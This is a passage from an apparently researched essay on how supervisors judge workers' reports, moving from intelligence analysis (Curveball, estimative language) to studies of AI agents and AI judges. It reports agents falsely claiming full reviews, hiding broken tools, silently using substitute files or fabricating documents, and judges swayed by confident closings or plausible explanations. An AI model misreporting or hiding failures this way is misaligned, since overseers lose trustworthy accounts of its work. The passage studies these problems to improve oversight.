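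His scheme didn't catch on at the time. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Kesselman (2008) found inconsistent usage throughout 58 years of American estimates. The most common expression she counted was "will", with more than 700 uses, although analysts can rarely be certain of what will happen.

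Intelligence Community Directive 203, which has set the American agencies' analytic standards since 2007, now includes a scale much like Kent's. In the 2015 version, "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts must also describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate evidence from assumptions. They may not combine a probability with a level of confidence in the same sentence, because the two are easy to confuse. For example, an analyst who has tested a coin can put the chance of heads at 50% with high confidence, but might put the chance that a rumour is true at 50% with low confidence because there is hardly any evidence either way.

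The agencies' assessment of smallpox in Iraq was of the second kind. In December 2001 they put the chance that Iraq's weapons programme included smallpox at 40% to 60% and rated their information "poor". In the body of the 2002 estimate, they wrote that the chances were even "although credible evidence is limited". They cut that qualification from the summary, partly to save space. A State Department analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that anybody who read only the summary would "absolutely" have been misled. The stated odds were the same in the summary and the body, so a standard scale would not have prevented this.

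### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services also address this problem with a two-part grade, such as B2. The letter, from A to F, rates the source's past reliability, with F for a source that nobody can judge. The number rates the item itself, because a usually reliable source can pass on something doubtful and an unknown one can tell the truth. In Kent's list, the numbers run from 1 (confirmed by independent or reliable sources) through "probably true" and "possibly true" to 5 ("probably false"), with 6 for information that nobody can judge.

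An F might have helped with Curveball by showing that nobody had established whether he was reliable, while the number could have recorded that his story seemed plausible. The word "credible" did not separate these two judgments. But somebody still has to choose the grade honestly. A Defense HUMINT interviewer suspected that the informant later exposed as a fabricator had been coached and had embellished his story, yet the report sent to analysts called him "reliable" and omitted those suspicions.

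People also find it hard to grade a source's reliability, given as a letter, separately from the credibility of its information, given as a number. In a study for the US Army, Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) found that the two grades mostly rose and fell together. This may be partly justified, since reliable sources tend to supply better information. But if the number only follows the letter, the reader learns nothing new from it.

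A grade also has to change when the evidence changes. When Defense HUMINT declared that informant a fabricator in May 2002, it sent out a notice but didn't recall his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the notice and recognise the report as his. They began using the report again in July, and it ended up in both the estimate and Powell's speech. The service now reissues such reports with the warning attached. In 2005, however, the agencies still had no system for tracing which finished papers relied on a discredited source.

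### A better record on ordinary forecasts

The overconfidence in the Curveball case does not seem typical of analysts' forecasts. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't, and their probabilities closely matched the outcomes. When their probabilities were off, they had mostly been too cautious. They were more underconfident on difficult forecasts than on easy ones, and also more underconfident on forecasts that mattered to policymakers, which counts against the idea that analysts routinely exaggerate when the stakes are high.

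Underconfidence can also make a supervisor check too much. Suppose a worker says it is 75% sure but is right 90% of the time. If an unnoticed error does 10 units of harm and the check is the same as before, a supervisor who believes the worker expects a gain of 2.25 from checking. The real gain is 0.9, slightly less than the effort the check takes, so checking such reports isn't worthwhile.

These results don't contradict the reviews of intelligence on Iraq. Canadian forecasters may differ from the American analysts of 2002, and they were answering a different sort of question. An analyst who forecasts whether a government will fall this year will know by December, and can learn from mistakes. But it may never become public whether a country has hidden laboratories, and in Iraq it took an invasion to find out. Researchers can only score forecasts whose outcomes become known.

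Calibration also counts every forecast equally, so good calibration doesn't limit how much damage each wrong forecast does. If an analyst makes 200 forecasts at 95% confidence and 190 come true, one more wrong forecast would have lowered the success rate only to 94.5%, even if that forecast had helped to start a war.

Errors can also occur together. Suppose an analyst relies on many sources, each of whom provides 100 claims. One source in twenty is a fabricator whose claims are all false, and the other sources' claims are all true. If the analyst is 95% sure of every claim, the analyst will be perfectly calibrated in the long run, but the false claims will come in batches of 100. Someone who scored the analyst on a few dozen honest sources would see no sign of this danger and might conclude that the analyst was underconfident.

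## How accurate AI workers' reports are

The software that runs an AI worker records every file it opens and every command it runs, so researchers can compare the worker's report with the record. They have found that workers' claims to have finished long tasks are often false.

### Reviews of files that nobody opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes OverclaimBench, a test made up of five review tasks for agents: auditing the security of a billing service, looking for risks in a cloud set-up, deciding whether a payments service was ready for release, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's work from its backlog. Each task had between 100 and 519 files. All the tasks were feasible, since the tools worked and the files fit in the context of every proprietary model tested. The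 prompt asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review and put no pressure on it to exaggerate.

Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. A program searched each run's record for lines that occur in only one file. A file counted as read if the agent or one of its subagents had seen at least one such line from it. This standard is lenient, since one line out of hundreds is enough.

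Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the final reports from those runs by what they said about the gap:

| Model | Runs that left a file unread | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
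| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falls in either of the last two columns, as 80.4% of these did.

For a supervisor that has only the report, the relevant figure is how often a reassuring report is false. Of the 988 reports that admitted no gap, 622 (63%) described work that had one. At least 53% of explicit claims of a full review were false, because 409 runs made the claim falsely and at most 366 could have made it truthfully.

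Some of the false claims were specific. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 program files and wrote that it had read all 221, "not a sample". One of the 46 files it skipped contained a defect that it missed. Other reports were misleading without containing a false sentence. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them.

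The models can also do a good job of reporting what they haven't checked. In one run on the proofs, Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of them line by line and that the main gap in its review was the 113 proofs in one folder that it hadn't read.

The researchers planted one to four defects in each task to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, partly because many were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. A supervisor therefore can't treat an admission as a sign of good work, but can learn from it that the work isn't finished.

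Agents also sometimes missed defects in text they had read. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that it had checked every line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and not checked the version in front of it. Better incentives wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake, just as they wouldn't prevent an agent from misreading a log.

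These rates don't carry over to ordinary tasks. The researchers chose large collections of interconnected files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may distort comparisons between different companies' models.

Using an AI judge is less of a concern here, because a program measured what each agent had read and the judge only classified how the agent's report described it. The judge classified each of the 774 reports eight times and gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were about whether the agent had claimed full coverage or had only failed to mention the gap, and both count as misleading. This shows that the judge is consistent, but its classifications could still be wrong.

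### What changes when the agent has to delegate

Smyth and colleagues ran a further 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models. In half of them, the instructions required the agent to give substantial parts of the work to subagents, and in the other half they forbade it:

| | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that left a file unread (of 600) | 342 | 195 |
| Of these, admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
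| Of these, misleading | 276 | 183 |
| Misleading share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Delegation improved the reviews. It also made reports that admitted no gaps more reliable, because the share of them that actually had one fell from 52% to 31%. But when a gap remained, the agent almost never disclosed it. Among reports with a gap, the share that didn't disclose it rose most for the Claude models, from 65% to 88%. For the GPT models, it was already 95%.

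There are several possible reasons. The remaining gaps may have been smaller and easier to overlook, since the average run with delegation opened 97.3% of the files, compared with 86.9% without. A subagent may have skipped files without saying so, leaving the main agent with no gap to disclose. Or the main agent may have heard about a gap and left it out. Only the second explanation, a subagent's unreported omission, would mean that a supervisor had believed a false report. The experiment's results don't show which explanation is right, because it compares the final report with everything the main agent and its subagents collectively read. But Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

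### Reports from ordinary coding sessions

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied software developers' own sessions with coding agents rather than purpose-built tests. They randomly selected sessions from logs the developers had agreed to share, took one report from each, and compared its claims with the record up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one *unfaithful* claim, meaning one that the record contradicted or did not fully support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so 37.2% isn't exactly the share of reports that contained a falsehood.

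The rate for individual claims is lower. The researchers' figures imply that roughly a fifth of the 2,356 claims they could settle were unfaithful, and that more than half of the unfaithful claims came from the 57 reports with three or more. A supervisor that finds one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the rest, although those 57 reports may have contained more unfaithful claims simply because they were longer.

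Yang and colleagues studied a separate set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had admitted it was wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of cases, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. For example, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the user's request was still unfinished.

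Another 13.3% misreported something the agent had observed. One agent cut a code checker's output down to a line saying that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then announced "All clean". That line could also appear when the checker had found errors. In 8.3% of cases the agent credited real work or evidence to the wrong thing, such as reporting a new version of a service as healthy on the strength of a test of the old version. The remaining type, faulty technical explanations, made up 12.4%. (Some claims belonged to more than one type.)

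In one of the faulty explanations, a supervisor dropped a worker's caveat. An agent was investigating why an app played no sound, and an assessment it had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this component carried no audio, although the evidence didn't single out that component and later tests didn't settle the matter. A possibility also became a finding when it was retold in the reports on Columbia and Curveball.

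These 339 claims depend on a user noticing a problem and an agent conceding it, so the percentages probably overstate the kinds of error that are easy to spot. Agents also sometimes give in to false accusations, so Yang and colleagues checked each claim against the record and set aside 56 that they couldn't settle. The 37.2% figure has neither problem because it comes from the random sample. However, one researcher did the labelling and a second only verified it. The developers were also early adopters working on public projects, so the rate inside companies could be different.

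Mistakes like these are hard to find even with the whole record available. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the reports and records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. With a procedure based on their list of error types, it found 87.0% and raised fewer false alarms. In the checking rule, that increase in $d$ means a check that prevented 6 units of harm would prevent almost 9.

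### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A supervisor who checks a reported number by searching the worker's files will often miss an error, because the number may be there but describe a different result. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers that nine AI agents had written about their own experiments and traced 211 reported results back to the agents' files. It found proper support for 158. Of the other 53, only 6 were missing from the files, and 47 were real numbers that belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a different statistic.

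One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Another credited its proposed method with a competing method's score. A search of the files would have found both numbers. In the samples, this kind of search accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. An AI verifier that saw the surrounding text and the best-matching entries still accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers.

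The researchers deliberately sampled more of the numbers that their software could trace, so the 53 unsupported numbers don't give an error rate. They also ran the software, which uses no AI model, on 99 of the papers. It certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6-sol, compared with 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. These percentages understate how many numbers have proper support, because the software misses most of those that do, but it missed them about equally often for different agents.

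Some workers' numbers are much easier to trace than others'. GPT-5.6-sol's were the second most traceable, but it was misleading in 95% of its incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. A worker can report its results fairly carefully and still misstate how much it read, so a supervisor shouldn't assume that a good record on one kind of claim extends to another.

The papers also show how much a measured failure rate can depend on the judge. They came from a benchmark in which GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the best-scoring agent, judged whether each paper described its work honestly. It passed 21 of 135. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers again, it passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6 of the same 30. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first.

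### Tasks that a worker can't do

A worker should find it easiest to admit failure when the task is impossible and the fault isn't its own. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as a broken tool or a missing file. They borrowed the idea of *upward deception* from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. If $\Phi$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $g$ is the goal, $R_f$ is the final report and $\tau$ is the record of the run, upward deception occurs when

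$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

An agent's report is a false success if it indicates success but the record shows failure, whether or not the agent meant to deceive.

When the tool for opening a file they needed didn't work, the models failed to report the problem in 27.5% to 97.5% of tasks, depending on the model. In another version, the model couldn't open the requested file but could open one with a similar name. In 90% of cases, the worst model used the other file without saying so. When they couldn't download a document, some models wrote a substitute and saved it as though it were the original. An agent that disclosed any of this counted as honest.

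GPT-5 judged the reports. The models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be out of date. The models hid failures more often when the task required a strict output format. If a supervisor's brief allows only the answers A, B, C or D, a worker has no obvious place to write that it couldn't open the file.

A worker can also overstate how sure it is of a fact. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Some of those answers may have been right, so these cases don't give an error rate. But in each one the model left out a doubt that would have helped a supervisor decide what to check.

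Newer models don't necessarily admit ignorance more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives more right answers but also more wrong ones.

### Why workers overclaim

Smyth and colleagues propose two explanations, both involving reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a grader scores the attempts. First, graders reward work that looks successful. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a review that appears complete, 0.4 to one that admits a gap, and 0 to one it catches making a false claim. An agent that has left some files unread then scores better on average by claiming a full review if the grader catches fewer than 60% of such claims. A grader that sees only the final report will catch few of them, so training will reinforce false claims.

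The most direct evidence that training can lead models to report false success comes from OpenAI. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI could see how it had trained the model, but this is a company's account of one older model. Yang and colleagues describe a model trained to imitate the output of software tools, which learned to add assurances of success. These raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. This case shows that training can produce the behaviour, though in a simulator rather than a worker. In separate experiments, false signs of success also easily misled AI judges.

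The other explanation doesn't require a grader that believes false reports. If training tasks are short, an agent may always do the work and always report that it has done it. Training then can't distinguish an agent that has learned to report completion only when it is true from one that has learned to end every task by claiming completion. Both get full marks until a task is long enough that one of them stops early. This would explain why Smyth and colleagues needed large collections of files to produce the behaviour. They didn't test either explanation, though, and the first fits equally well, because falsely claiming completion also saves more effort on long tasks.

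The two explanations suggest different fixes. If graders are at fault, they need to see the record of the run and compare the report with it. If the training tasks are at fault, developers need to include tasks that agents often fail to finish, and reward agents that admit it. OpenAI has tried something close to the second fix, training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

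Nobody has published what the rate would have been without the training, so this result doesn't prove that the training failed. The training may also have taught a narrower lesson than OpenAI intended, so that the model learned to say when a task can't be done but not when it has stopped early, such as after 75 files.

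## Experiments on AI judges that see only text

Workers' reports are often false, so a supervisor needs to be able to tell which ones to doubt. Researchers have mostly studied this ability in *AI judges*, models that grade other models' work. A judge usually has to reach its verdict by reading a text, without opening files or running tests. A supervisor that decides whether to believe a report without checking it is in much the same position, although a supervisor with tools could have checked.

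### Hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of whether tone affects AI judges. The researchers took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions. GPT-4o then added a phrase such as "I am confident that" to one copy of each answer and a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" to another. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and one version, and had to say whether that version was correct.

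The results for GPT-4's answers show how much the judges differed:

| Judge | GPT-4's answer | Accepted when plain | Accepted when strengthened | Accepted when hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Right | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wrong | 53.2% | 38.4% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o | Right | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 17.9% | 16.7% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Right | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
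| GPT-4-turbo | Wrong | 8.3% | 8.6% | 11.5% |

Hedging made GPT-4o reject 19 percentage points more of the right answers but only 6.5 points more of the wrong ones. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and became slightly more lenient.

Phrases stressing certainty didn't help an answer, and most judges marked answers containing them down slightly, possibly because the phrases sounded odd. In a companion test, for example, one answer said that 5 seconds is "very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". The safest style was a flat statement that didn't mention certainty, like "All tests pass".

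Nine people also judged 100 of the answers, three people for each version. They were right 87.3% of the time on both plain and strengthened answers, and 87.0% on hedged ones. Like the AI judges, they had the reference answer, so they could ignore the tone and compare. Several AI judges were still swayed by tone. People can be swayed too when they don't know the answer. The participants in Fregosi's puzzle experiment, who had no reference answer, often rejected good suggestions labelled "low confidence".

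These judges are now old, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive to tone. But graders like them could have affected how workers learned to write. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them. Training a worker against such a grader would teach it to leave out the doubts that its supervisor needs.

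### Finished, or only said to be finished

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether judges notice false successes. Most of the data came from a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers with flights, shop orders or phone service. A program decides whether each run succeeded by comparing the system's final state with the correct one.

Eight models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures, the agent told the customer in its closing message that the job was done. A program identified these messages by phrases such as "has been processed", and a person who reviewed 200 of its labels agreed with 91.5% of them. These false claims occurred in 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

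False claims of success made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the phone-service tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Perhaps an agent is less likely to claim success when the customer can reply that the phone still doesn't work. But the 3% is only 15 cases from one kind of task, and Advani treats the effect of independent verification as a hypothesis.

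Five judges then read a sample of 295 runs, including the agent's tool calls and their results, and said whether the agent had completed the task and how sure they were. Advani scored the judges by *AUROC*, which Li and Steyvers used for confidence scores. Here it measures how well a judge's ratings separate false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | All the agent's prose removed | With a checklist | Turn by turn |
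|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.576 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.517 | 0.535 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.538 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.494 | 0.458 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | 0.550 | 0.522 | 0.513 |

No configuration scored above 0.65. Three of the judges were also tested with the official task specification, which listed the actions the agent should have taken, and the best of them scored 0.632.

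Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with completion language 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs that admitted failure, regardless of whether the runs had succeeded. This gap is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks, because an agent that admits failure has nearly always failed, while about half of the other runs in the sample had succeeded. A sensible judge that saw only the closing messages would also have rated the two groups very differently.

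Removing the closing message is a better test. It raised the scores of four of the five judges, but the average only rose from 0.53 to 0.56. If the message had been the main problem, the judges should have done much better without it. They seem to struggle mostly with working out from the tool calls whether the agent made the right changes.

A small additional experiment kept the tool calls the same but changed what the agent said about them. GPT-4o rewrote admissions of failure as confident claims of success, so "I'm unable to process this refund" became a message saying the refund had gone through. As judges, both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed their verdicts in 11 of 45 cases. In those cases, a false claim outweighed the unchanged record, which is over-trust in the second sense. But the rewriting changed what the agent claimed as well as how confident it sounded, so the experiment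 doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

Simple text classifiers did much better than the judges. They count words and pairs of words and learn which ones tend to accompany false successes. They scored about 0.83 on tasks they hadn't seen in training, so the transcripts contained useful clues that the judges missed. However, the classifiers had learned from thousands of runs with known outcomes, while the judges had no such feedback. The classifiers also depended on the vocabulary of each business. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail ones, and vice versa, even the best averaged only about 0.70.

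Advani reports that a classifier that flags 10% of runs finds 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge. The reported figures imply that false successes made up almost half of the judge's sample but only about 7% of the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its sample could have found only about a fifth of the false successes. The AUROC scores are a fairer comparison because they don't depend on how common false successes are in each sample. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, so it can suggest which runs to check but can't replace checking them.

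In a second benchmark, agents use apps for email, shopping and payments, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, with no closing prose. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent wrote "success". Three judges read lists of the agents' actions, and the best score was 0.537.

This suggests judges can struggle even without confident language to mislead them, but the test has a flaw because every run in the sample had failed. The sample contained 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, so a judge that correctly gave all 200 the same low rating would score 0.5. The result shows the judges couldn't pick out the agents that had made false claims, but it doesn't show they thought the failed tasks had succeeded.

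All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five, scored best under every prompt. But in Yang and colleagues' study of coding sessions, the much newer GPT-6 Astra still missed about 40% of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them.

### Advice that contradicts the judge

A supervisor sometimes has its own view before a report arrives. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model changes its view when another model disagrees. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two numbers was a city's latitude, and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. They then told it the answer and accuracy of another model, which didn't exist, so they could choose both.

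Bayes' rule gives the ideal response. If the model is sure of its first answer with probability $q$, and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, its confidence should become

$$\frac{q(1-a)}{q(1-a)+(1-q)a}$$

If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should drop to 63%, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, it changed its confidence by 2.58 times the ideal amount on average. In this example, a change that large would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers.

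Even advice no better than a coin toss influenced Gemma's answers. When an adviser that was right 50% of the time on two-way questions disagreed with Gemma, it still switched its answer more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77%.

When the adviser agreed with Gemma, Gemma moved only 1.095 times as far as it should have, so it didn't overrate advice in general. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 39% of cases if it could see its own first answer, compared with 85% if it couldn't. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma still gave opposing advice twice its proper weight after they allowed for the extra confidence it gained from seeing its first answer. GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight.

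A supervisor that suspects a problem after reading part of a log could therefore give up a correct suspicion too easily when a worker contradicts it. It might be less likely to do so if its own finding is still in its context, but it would then also resist workers who are right. The experiment didn't test whether a confident tone would make this worse, because the adviser's accuracy was given as a plain number and its tone never changed.

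### A plausible explanation

Workers often explain why their answer is right. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how such explanations affect 14 models that judge answers to questions about pictures, including charts and medical scans. For each picture, question and answer, they changed only the explanation. These judges see more than text, so they resemble a supervisor that has the log as well as the report.

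| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 70.3% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written together with the answer | 71.4% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges accept more of everything. To find out whether they also became better or worse at telling right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used *signal detection theory*, which separates how well a judge discriminates ($d'$) from how readily it accepts ($c$):

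$$d' = z(\text{wrong rejected}) - z(\text{right rejected})$$

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(\text{wrong rejected}) + z(\text{right rejected})]$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and a lower $c$ means a judge accepts more readily. Calculated from the average rates in the table, a plain justification raises $d'$ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers $c$ from −0.46 to −0.84. When the researchers averaged over the individual judges, they also found a clear shift towards acceptance and no clear change in discrimination.

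Whether that shift is harmful overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a supervisor responds like the average judge and receives 100 reports, 80 of them right. Plain justifications would add about 2.5 false acceptances and remove about 8.6 false rejections. The supervisor would be worse off only if a false acceptance did more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a false rejection. It likely would for the payment software, but perhaps not for the throwaway script.

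When wrong answers came with explanations, open models' rejection rate fell by about 20 percentage points. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary models but rose for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, although explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of pictures. Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On easy questions that they answered correctly 93.2% of the time, persuasive arguments still lowered their rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

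### Confidence, length or detail

An explanation makes a report longer, more fluent and more detailed, any of which could sway a judge. Cai and colleagues included two controls to separate these effects. Empty explanations, which added general text with no information about the question, made judges slightly less willing to accept an answer. Explanations taken from another question, which were just as fluent and used the right vocabulary, made them much less willing. So neither extra text nor fluency was enough to persuade judges, and the explanation had to support the particular answer. However, the explanations taken from another question visibly didn't fit, which may have hidden some benefit from fluency.

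On average, a persuasive style did not make arguments more misleading to the judges. The researchers tried 41 techniques, from threats to dense information, and had three models rate how rhetorical each argument sounded. The ratings did not correlate with how much the arguments misled the judges.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) comes closest to testing tone alone. Five small open models chose between two paraphrases of the same summary. Rewriting one paraphrase in a more assertive tone, without changing its facts, shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points. Padding one with redundant text had an effect of the same size. The effect of assertive tone grew to 8 to 14 points when the judges first had to reason about fluency and three other criteria. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and its judges are far smaller than the models in most products.

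Padding matters less to stronger judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a measure of bias towards padded answers was 0.547 for a very small model and about 0.13 for the stronger ones. Layout can matter more than length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared identical content with and without formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of five judges chose the formatted version in 73% to 97% of 30 pairs, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. A worker that reports in bullet points may therefore gain an advantage unrelated to its confidence or the quality of its work.

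People are also open to such influences. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates between two AI models about who committed a crime. Giving one side extra length, jargon, fallacies or an early anchor moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. The study can't show how susceptible AI judges are, because Liu and colleagues used them only to select debates that had swayed at least one of them.

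None of these experiments varies confidence and detail independently in the same reports. Doing so would take four versions of each report:

| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | "All tests pass." | "All 40 tests pass, including the 6 for payments." |
| Hedged | "I think all tests pass." | "I think all 40 tests pass, including the 6 for payments." |

Researchers could pad the shorter versions with neutral text to equalise their length, and show judges each version twice, once with a complete log and once with a log that stops at test 20. If judges accepted the assertive versions more often at both levels of detail, that would suggest tone affects their decisions independently of detail. If they mainly favoured the detailed versions, a worker could gain trust by adding a number, even if it hadn't counted anything.

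## Experiments on AI supervisors with workers and tools

Most of the judges in those experiments could only read a text. A supervisor in practice can usually open the log and count the tests, but it may not do so. Researchers have tested models that assign reading to other models, and models that can inspect finished work with their own tools.

### When a weaker worker does the reading

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) asked AI supervisors 180 questions about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. Each question had two possible answers, and the evidence was in a set of files. Some files were misleading, but the genuine record was always among them. The supervisor either searched the files itself or had a worker search them and report back.

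The number of wrong answers out of 180 depended heavily on who did the reading:

| Supervisor | Weaker worker | Supervisor reads | Weaker worker reads | Equally strong worker reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 44 | 1 |

The errors almost disappeared when the worker was as strong as the supervisor, and the weaker workers caused none when all the files were genuine, so delegation alone didn't cause the errors.

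The two rows involve different misleading files, so they don't show which company's supervisor is better. Results also varied a lot with the material. In one condition, both supervisors were wrong on nearly every question even when they read the files themselves, so a worker could hardly add to their errors. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol made no errors with or without a worker.

The paper's title also overstates the result for Opus 5. When Haiku 4.5 answered the questions alone, it got 136 wrong, so the team did much better than its weakest member. Opus 5 may have rejected some of Haiku's claims, or Haiku may have done better because Opus 5 asked it to summarise the files rather than choose an answer, as it had to when working alone.

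### Doubts that the worker leaves out

The misleading files contained a sign that they were unreliable. Opus 5 pointed it out in all 180 runs when it opened the files itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 runs. When relying on these reports, Opus 5 gave the wrong answer in 21 of the 96 runs where the report mentioned the sign (22%) and 54 of the 84 runs where it didn't (64%).

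The supervisor is hard to blame for most of the 54 errors, because the report gave it little reason to doubt the claim. In the other 21 runs, Opus 5 saw the warning and still accepted the claim, which is over-trust even if it couldn't check further. It made this mistake once when it read the files itself. A warning may seem less serious in a worker's summary than in the original.

The missing warnings may not have caused the errors, since Haiku may have left warnings out in the runs that were harder anyway. In a second condition, the supervisor was wrong in 4 of the 55 runs where the report kept the sign and 16 of the 125 where it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

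Doubts can also get lost outside workers' reports. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) found that summaries and stored notes can keep a claim but leave out that nobody verified it, much as happened with the claims of the informant Curveball.

### Unable to check, or not inclined to

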